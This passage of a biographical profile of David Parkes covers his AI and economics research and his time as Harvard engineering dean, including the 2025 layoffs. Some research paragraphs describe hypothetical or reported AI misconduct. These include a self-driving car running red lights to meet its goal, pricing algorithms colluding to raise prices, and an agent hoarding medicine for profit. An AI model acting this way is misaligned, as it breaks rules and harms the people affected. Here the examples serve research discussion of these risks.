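Their fullest example is an earlier experiment with an investment game. Four players receive coins in each round, and one of them may get 10 while the others get as few as 2. Each decides how much to pay into a common fund, which grows before it is divided among the players. If everyone receives an equal share, the richest player loses by contributing and soon stops. If shares depend on how much each player contributed, the richest player gains most and the other three dislike the rule.

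The researchers recorded people playing under existing rules, trained neural networks to imitate their play and their votes, and used these networks to train a planner to win votes. The planner learned to measure each contribution as a share of what the player had, so giving 5 coins out of 10 counted the same as giving 1 out of 2. It returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half. New groups of people preferred this rule to the researchers' alternatives and to rules applied by people acting as the planner.

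Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in the method. The planner needs a model of how people will act under the new rules, but the available data come from people who acted under the old ones. One remedy is to test each new rule on people, collect new data and retrain. In a version that began with random rules, about seven rounds were enough to beat strong alternatives designed by humans.

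They also admit several risks:

- **Manipulation.** Neither the learned rules nor the training process is guaranteed to withstand strategic behaviour. People who know that their choices will train a planner may act so as to sway it.
- **Majority rule.** A planner that maximises votes can override legitimate minority views, and the result depends on whom the researchers ask.
- **Opacity.** People may not be able to understand or challenge rules that a neural network produced.
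- **Loss of democratic control.** Some critics fear an "algocracy", in which machines instead of voters decide the rules of society.

The first risk shows how this work differs from the work on auctions. GemNet's guarantee that bidders can't gain by lying depends on an exact description of what they want. Rules learned from human behaviour don't need that description, so they lack the guarantee. Tacchetti and colleagues regard the field as still largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

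### Rules for AI agents

Parkes had set out a different relation between economics and AI ten years earlier in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015), a *Science* article written with Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan. The article starts from *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of traditional economic theory. Real people fit that description badly, but AI researchers try to build machines that come close to it. Parkes and Wellman call such a machine *machina economicus*. They argue that economists' theories of how to design rules may suit AI agents better than they suit people, and that an economy of such agents could use rules quite unlike those made for humans.

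In the Harvard Magazine interview *Harvard's David Parkes on artificial intelligence and economic reasoning*, Parkes used search engines' advertising auctions as an example. When advertisers paid what they bid, they used software that tried to bid just enough to keep their place. Suppose one advertiser values a single slot at 10 and another values it at 6. Their programs outbid each other until the price reaches 6 and the second drops out. The first then cuts its bid, so the second returns and the cycle starts again. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, the first can bid 10, pay 6 and leave its bid alone. With only one slot, this is the VCG mechanism. Changing the rules makes the software agents' task easier without requiring cleverer agents.

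"We don't claim that AI will ever be perfectly rational," Parkes told the magazine, explaining that some problems are too hard for any computer to solve exactly. He added that AI may depart from rationality in its own ways, so it might need its own economic theory.

He also saw dangers in machines that pursue a goal too literally. In Harvard SEAS's *The unintended consequences of rationality*, an interview from the same year, he imagined a self-driving car told to reach the city as quickly as possible, which might run red lights after weighing the chance of getting caught. He mentioned concerns about how high-speed trading programs affect the fairness of stock markets, and said that economists and policymakers should study how AI will affect work.

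In remarks to Harvard Magazine, Parkes asked how anyone could verify that a system will always do the right thing. He said society would first have to agree on what "right" means, which could be fair, lawful or best for total welfare. He also asked who would be liable if a person's software agent caused a death through a chain of events that was very hard to foresee. The magazine's example is an agent that buys up a medicine to profit later, depriving a patient who needs it immediately. Parkes raised the possibility of new laws but didn't propose any.

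He then served on the first panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, according to the Harvard Gazette. The project, based at Stanford University, periodically asks experts to assess AI and its effects on society. His membership shows that his peers sought his judgement, but readers can't tell what each member thinks from the panel's joint conclusions.

The same caution applies to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a longer and more recent document on the agents that Parkes and Wellman had anticipated. It distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail.

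Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on US driving rules and another on Indian ones, then tested whether the two would clear a path for an emergency vehicle. The two models failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

In conflict, agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could be better for some without being worse for others. For example, an AI assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If many assistants do this, nobody can get a table.

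Collusion is cooperation between parties who are supposed to compete. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, and Hammond and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithms raised profit margins by 28% in local markets with two competitors. Algorithms can learn to keep prices high without being told to collude, so each station's owner may have wanted only a better price for their own fuel.

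The document treats mechanism design as one possible remedy for conflict. A designer, or a learning system like the AI Economist's planner, can pay or charge agents to make cooperation worthwhile. But Hammond and colleagues found in early 2025 that nobody had yet applied such methods to agents built on language models, or to real settings with the means to monitor and reward them. They add that agents that learn from human writing may pick up human habits such as vengefulness, so rules designed for *machina economicus*, the rational machine described in 2015, may not suit them.

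The document has 44 authors. Wellman led a section, and Parkes, one of 13 advisers, gave guidance on six sections, including those on conflict and collusion but not the one on miscoordination. According to a note, authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim. So although Parkes's name on the document is good evidence that he takes the subject seriously, it reveals little about his position on any particular risk.

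Neither Parkes's web page nor the two 2025 papers contain a statement in his own name about catastrophic risk from AI or how governments should regulate AI. His 2015 questions about liability and new laws come closest, and they predate the language-model agents that Hammond and colleagues discuss.

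## Leading Harvard programmes and the engineering school

### Posts before the deanship

Parkes had been running parts of Harvard for ten years when he became dean. From 2013 to 2017 he was area dean for computer science. SEAS consists of areas, such as bioengineering and applied mathematics, each with its own head. Today, according to Harvard SEAS's *Leadership*, the head of an area mentors its tenure-track professors, oversees its searches and promotions, and is responsible for its concentration, Harvard's word for an undergraduate major.

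In those years Harvard was planning to move much of the school across the Charles River from Cambridge to Allston, in Boston. Parkes co-chaired a committee on the move and, according to the Harvard Gazette, was one of three professors who helped design the new Science and Engineering Complex. Harvard's president, Drew Faust, had said that almost all the SEAS faculty would move. By October 2015 the plan was to move only two-thirds of them, The Harvard Crimson (2015) reported, and the school still didn't know who would go. Frank Doyle, then the school's dean, said that moving groups was disruptive because they have ties to one another. The faculty did end up split between the two campuses, and Parkes later had to deal with the results.

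In 2017 Parkes and the biostatistician Francesca Dominici became the founding co-directors of the Harvard Data Science Initiative, which brings computer scientists and statisticians together with specialists in fields such as law, medicine and public health. He remained co-director until he became dean.

Parkes also helped to start several teaching programmes, according to Harvard FAS's *New SEAS Dean*. He helped lead the development of a master's degree in data science and co-chaired it from 2017 to 2022. The computer science and statistics faculties run the degree jointly. With Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School, he was founding co-director of the Harvard Business Analytics Program, which teaches managers to use AI and data analysis. In 2021 he became the first faculty chair of a summer programme in data science for undergraduates.

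SEAS belongs to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS). In 2020 Claudine Gay, then its dean, appointed him to a 13-member group studying the future of the FAS, which gave him an early view of Harvard's financial problems. The group found that the FAS had built up a long-term deficit, according to Moskowitz's *Deep structural deficit in the FAS forces longer-game reset*, an article the FAS itself published. In the first decade of the 2000s the FAS had increased its tenured and tenure-track faculty from 592 to 722, spent more on financial aid and added 1.2 million square feet of space, much of it for the sciences.

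The annual accounts still looked balanced because they left out the cost of maintaining the oldest buildings and the borrowing that paid for it. The economists Jeremy Stein and John Campbell led the group's work on budgeting. Parkes therefore had good reason to know, three years before he became dean, that a Harvard budget could look balanced despite a shortage of cash.

### A school inside a faculty

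The FAS also contains Harvard College, where the undergraduates study, and the graduate school of arts and sciences. SEAS was a division of the FAS until Harvard made it a school in 2007.

The dean of SEAS authorises searches for new professors, directs and approves promotion reviews, and chairs a steering committee of most of the area heads and several senior administrators. He also plans the school's strategy, coordinates its fundraising, and speaks for it to Harvard's president, provost and other deans. He has much less control over the school's income than over hiring and promotion. SEAS gets about 41% of its funding from the university's endowment and about 33% from sponsors such as federal agencies, according to a column in the Harvard Independent, a student newspaper, that cites Harvard's financial reporting for the 2025 fiscal year. The dean can't set the tax on the endowment or the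 terms of the sponsors' funding.

The deanship opened up when Doyle left to become provost of Brown University, according to Harvard Magazine's *Parkes Named Harvard Engineering and Applied Sciences Dean* (2023). Michael Smith, a computer scientist and former dean of the FAS, ran the school in the meantime. Parkes, who had just spent his sabbatical at DeepMind, took over on 15 October 2023. He is the fourth dean since SEAS became a school and the first to come from its own faculty. His predecessors were two physicists and a chemical engineer.

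Harvard's leaders said they chose him for his record of working across departments. In the announcement, Gay, by then the university's president, called him "an outstanding convener and connector". The data science programmes are some evidence of this, since each needed the agreement of more than one department or school. In his first term as dean, he also taught CS 136, his course on economics and computation, which typically attracts more than 200 students.

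### Priorities and hiring

Parkes set out his plans in two interviews in the autumn of 2023. In Harvard SEAS's *Q&A with Dean Parkes*, he described engineering as a bridge between what scientists discover and what society needs. He told The Harvard Crimson that his priorities were AI and climate change, and that the school was still working out a third. By January 2025 the faculty had settled on health engineering as the third, and the climate priority had become "climate and energy".

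Parkes argues that engineers can get the technology right and still fail if it doesn't connect with society. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Deans of Arts and Engineering on Plans and Priorities*, he gave the example of a new way to deliver a drug. It may work in the laboratory, but it will improve few people's health unless manufacturers can produce it at scale, at a reasonable cost and within the regulations. The school therefore needs people who understand law, government and economics, and Parkes sees its place inside the FAS as an advantage.

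His view of climate change is more open to dispute. He said in the SEAS interview that people have always wanted to do more, and that asking them to do less wouldn't work. He thought new technology should instead let them do what they want without harming the planet. This is a prediction about politics and behaviour as much as engineering, and he offered no evidence for it. He also said that AI could do good but carried "perils if we don't get it right", without naming any.

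The school had too few professors for these ambitions. In early 2025, one in four Harvard undergraduates had a SEAS concentration, but only one in seven FAS faculty members taught there. On those figures, SEAS had twice as many concentrators per professor as the rest of the FAS.

The school had made 15 appointments since January 2023, seven of them after Parkes took over. Three of the 15 were joint posts in machine learning with the Kempner Institute, a Harvard centre that studies natural and artificial intelligence. The seven were not Parkes's work alone, because he completed a group of climate-related appointments that Doyle had begun. The school planned up to eight more appointments.

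That would narrow the gap only slightly. If the FAS has 700 professors, 100 of them in SEAS, the school would need another 100 to raise its share to a quarter by hiring alone. Some of the new appointments would also only replace professors who leave.

In early 2025, Parkes also planned to review the undergraduate engineering curriculum, start an entrepreneurship programme, and add a concentration in technology for energy and sustainability. He wanted to introduce new master's degrees and repair the school's older buildings in Cambridge.

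### The first semester

Professors spoke warmly of Parkes when The Harvard Crimson asked about him after his first semester. Eric Mazur, a professor of applied physics, said that morale had been low because of the split between Cambridge and Allston, and that many professors felt they had no say in how the school was run. Parkes moved the steering committee's weekly meetings from Allston to Cambridge so that nobody would feel left out. The computer scientist Stephanie Gil mentioned the office hours he held for faculty and staff. Venkatesh Narayanamurti, the school's first dean, praised his empathy, and Boaz Barak, also a computer scientist, credited him in part for the school's stability while the rest of the university was in turmoil.

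The details about meetings and office hours are better evidence than the general praise. These professors were speaking publicly about their own dean, and at least two of them, including Gil, were assistant professors whose promotion reviews he would direct. They were also judging him before he had to make large cuts. He took office during what The Crimson described as a period of large funding increases.

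### The layoffs of October 2025

In spring 2025 the Trump administration froze nearly $3 billion in federal funding to Harvard. The university set up a $250 million fund to keep research going at the schools that suffered most, including SEAS, according to The Harvard Gazette (2025). A judge later ordered the government to restore the money, and by October the government had reinstated more than 900 awards.

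That year SEAS also stopped admitting students to concurrent master's programmes in bioengineering, electrical engineering, and materials science and mechanical engineering, in which undergraduates earn a master's degree alongside their bachelor's. It gave an academic reason. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Harvard To Phase Out Concurrent Master’s Degrees in 3 Engineering Programs*, a SEAS spokesperson said professors in those fields had made the decision because they preferred to send students who wanted intensive training to the specialised bachelor of science degree. The three programmes had fewer than ten students in total, so closing them can't have saved much money. Four other concurrent programmes, including the one in computer science, continued.

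On 9 October 2025 Parkes told SEAS staff by email that the school would lay people off and reorganise several offices. He didn't say how many people would lose their jobs. The Harvard Union of Clerical and Technical Workers said the school was cutting about 25% of the SEAS staff the union represented. The Boston Globe, citing an unnamed source, put the total at roughly 40 people, including staff outside the union. The Harvard Crimson at first reported the 25% as a share of all the school's staff in *Harvard’s School of Engineering and Applied Sciences Lays Off 25% of HUCTW* (2025), then corrected the article.

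Later that month, *Harvard Lays Off Student Advisers and Lecturers in SEAS Cuts*, by Patel and Sundar, gave a better count of roughly 35 layoffs, or about 15% of all SEAS staff. The count came from a list they had obtained, which the school gave employees under a Massachusetts rule against age discrimination.

Parkes's email gave three new reasons and one old one:

- **The endowment tax.** Congress had raised the federal tax on Harvard's endowment income. The rate is now 8%, and the FAS expects it to reduce what it can spend by up to $100 million a year.
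- **Indirect research costs.** Federal agencies pay for a project and then add a percentage for things like buildings, power and administration. Parkes expected them to cut that percentage. If a grant provides $100,000 for the project and the rate falls from 60% to 40%, the school loses $20,000 but still has to heat the laboratory.
- **Research funding.** He mentioned changes in how research money was allocated.
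- **Older deficits.** He wrote that SEAS had faced "significant financial challenges for years".

The school was already freezing pay for staff and faculty, pausing building projects that could wait, renting less space and cutting other expenses. Parkes wrote that these measures weren't enough, and he took responsibility for the layoffs, writing, "I have made the difficult decision to lay off members of our staff".

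The union objected that nobody had shown the cuts to be necessary. It said it had asked for the expected deficit and the number of layoffs needed to close it, and that SEAS administrators "were unable or unwilling" to provide them. It called the cuts the largest at any Harvard school in decades and at least three times deeper than those in any other part of the university. The second comparison is hard to check because not all the other schools had disclosed their numbers. The union also asked members to report unnecessary spending by SEAS, such as food at conferences and consultants' fees.

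The endowment tax and the threat to indirect costs were still real pressures after the federal grants returned, so the return of the grants strengthens the union's case less than it might seem to. SEAS doesn't publish its own accounts, and the available figures, which describe the FAS or the whole university, can't show whether it needed to lay off 35 people, 20, or none. The school may have had a sound calculation, but it didn't show one to the laid-off workers or their union.

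In the 2023 SEAS interview, Parkes said that leadership begins with trust, and that trust requires transparency. He recalled becoming captain of a cycling team as a graduate student at Pennsylvania, although he wasn't the fastest rider, because his teammates trusted him to drive the bikes to races.

### What students lost

Nearly a dozen of the 35 posts directly supported students. Patel and Sundar found no earlier cost-cutting at Harvard that directly affected posts serving undergraduates. According to the list, the school chose which posts to cut based on its present and future needs, how critical each job was to those needs, and how long the employee had worked there.

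Two of the people who lost their jobs, Christopher Lombardo in electrical engineering and Bryan Yoon in environmental science and engineering, were lecturers and the main academic advisers for every student in their fields. They helped students choose courses and meet graduation requirements. Lombardo had also designed a course in which students earned credit for work with Engineering Without Borders, a student group that builds clean-water systems in countries such as Kenya and the Dominican Republic. He expected the course to end when he left. Yoon told students that professors and other staff would take over his duties.

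"I believe that these student-facing layoffs run counter to the mission of SEAS," Lombardo wrote. Kimmy Thompson, a student of Yoon's, said it was unfair that students in her field would lose an adviser when so many others at the College still had one. Yoon's field was also close to the centre of Parkes's climate priority. Handing advising to professors may save a salary, but it takes up their time, and the school already had too few professors.

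In August 2025, before the layoffs, SEAS limited its introductory mechanical engineering course to 30 students, according to the Independent column by Kalvin Frank, a mechanical engineering student. One track of the engineering degree requires the course, and the Class of 2022 had 84 mechanical engineering concentrators. The professor told students that the school was looking into a second offering in the spring.

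Frank argued that SEAS and Harvard were investing in buildings and prestige while neglecting the people who teach and support students. His main example, the $750 million Enterprise Research Campus in Allston, is weak because it is a commercial development beside the school, and Parkes couldn't have spent its budget on lecturers. The course limit supports his complaint better because it shows a shortage of teaching in a core subject.

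### The school in 2026

In March 2026 students told The Harvard Crimson that the layoffs had strained laboratories, courses and support networks. In May the newspaper's profile *David Parkes Has a Plan for SEAS* described him as trying to unite the school around AI, climate and entrepreneurship. It suggested that rebuilding trust inside the school might be his biggest challenge.

The rest of the FAS then made its own cuts. Its long-term deficit was about $350 million, or roughly 20% of its annual budget, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences Faces a $350 Million Deficit*. Over the summer it eliminated 165 positions, which could save roughly $20 million a year, less than a tenth of the deficit (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026, *FAS Could Save Roughly $20 Million Annually After Staff Cuts*). The scale of these cuts makes it more plausible that SEAS also had a serious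 problem in 2025, but it doesn't settle whether Parkes chose the right posts to cut.

Some of his plans went ahead. In the autumn of 2026 SEAS began a trial that lets engineering students do their final-year project for an outside client, such as a company. A new concentration in energy, climate and the environment also admitted its first official group of students, after professors approved it by 215 votes to 3 in April. It is broader than the technology concentration Parkes had described in early 2025. Three of its four tracks belong to other parts of the FAS, and SEAS hosts the fourth, on science and engineering for sustainable solutions.

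The summer layoffs made the launch harder. Jason Beckfield, a sociologist who chairs one of the other tracks, said in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard’s New Climate Concentration Faces Staffing Challenges After FAS Layoffs* (2026) that the layoffs had slowed work on advising, course listings and websites. He and a colleague said that SEAS, which had cut its own staff a year earlier, had informally helped with administration.

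The same article, published on 27 October 2026, names Parkes as dean and gives the most recent evidence on his climate priority. Lene Hau, who chairs the SEAS track, said he had worked "very closely" with her and was open to discussing money and new posts. Hau is not an independent judge, because she is also the school's academic dean for education. Beckfield, who is better placed to compare, said SEAS had been more successful than the three FAS divisions at making climate-related appointments. The school had recently hired an assistant professor who works on batteries. In September it began searching for a specialist in water technology, who will also teach and advise students in the climate concentration, according to the advertisement.
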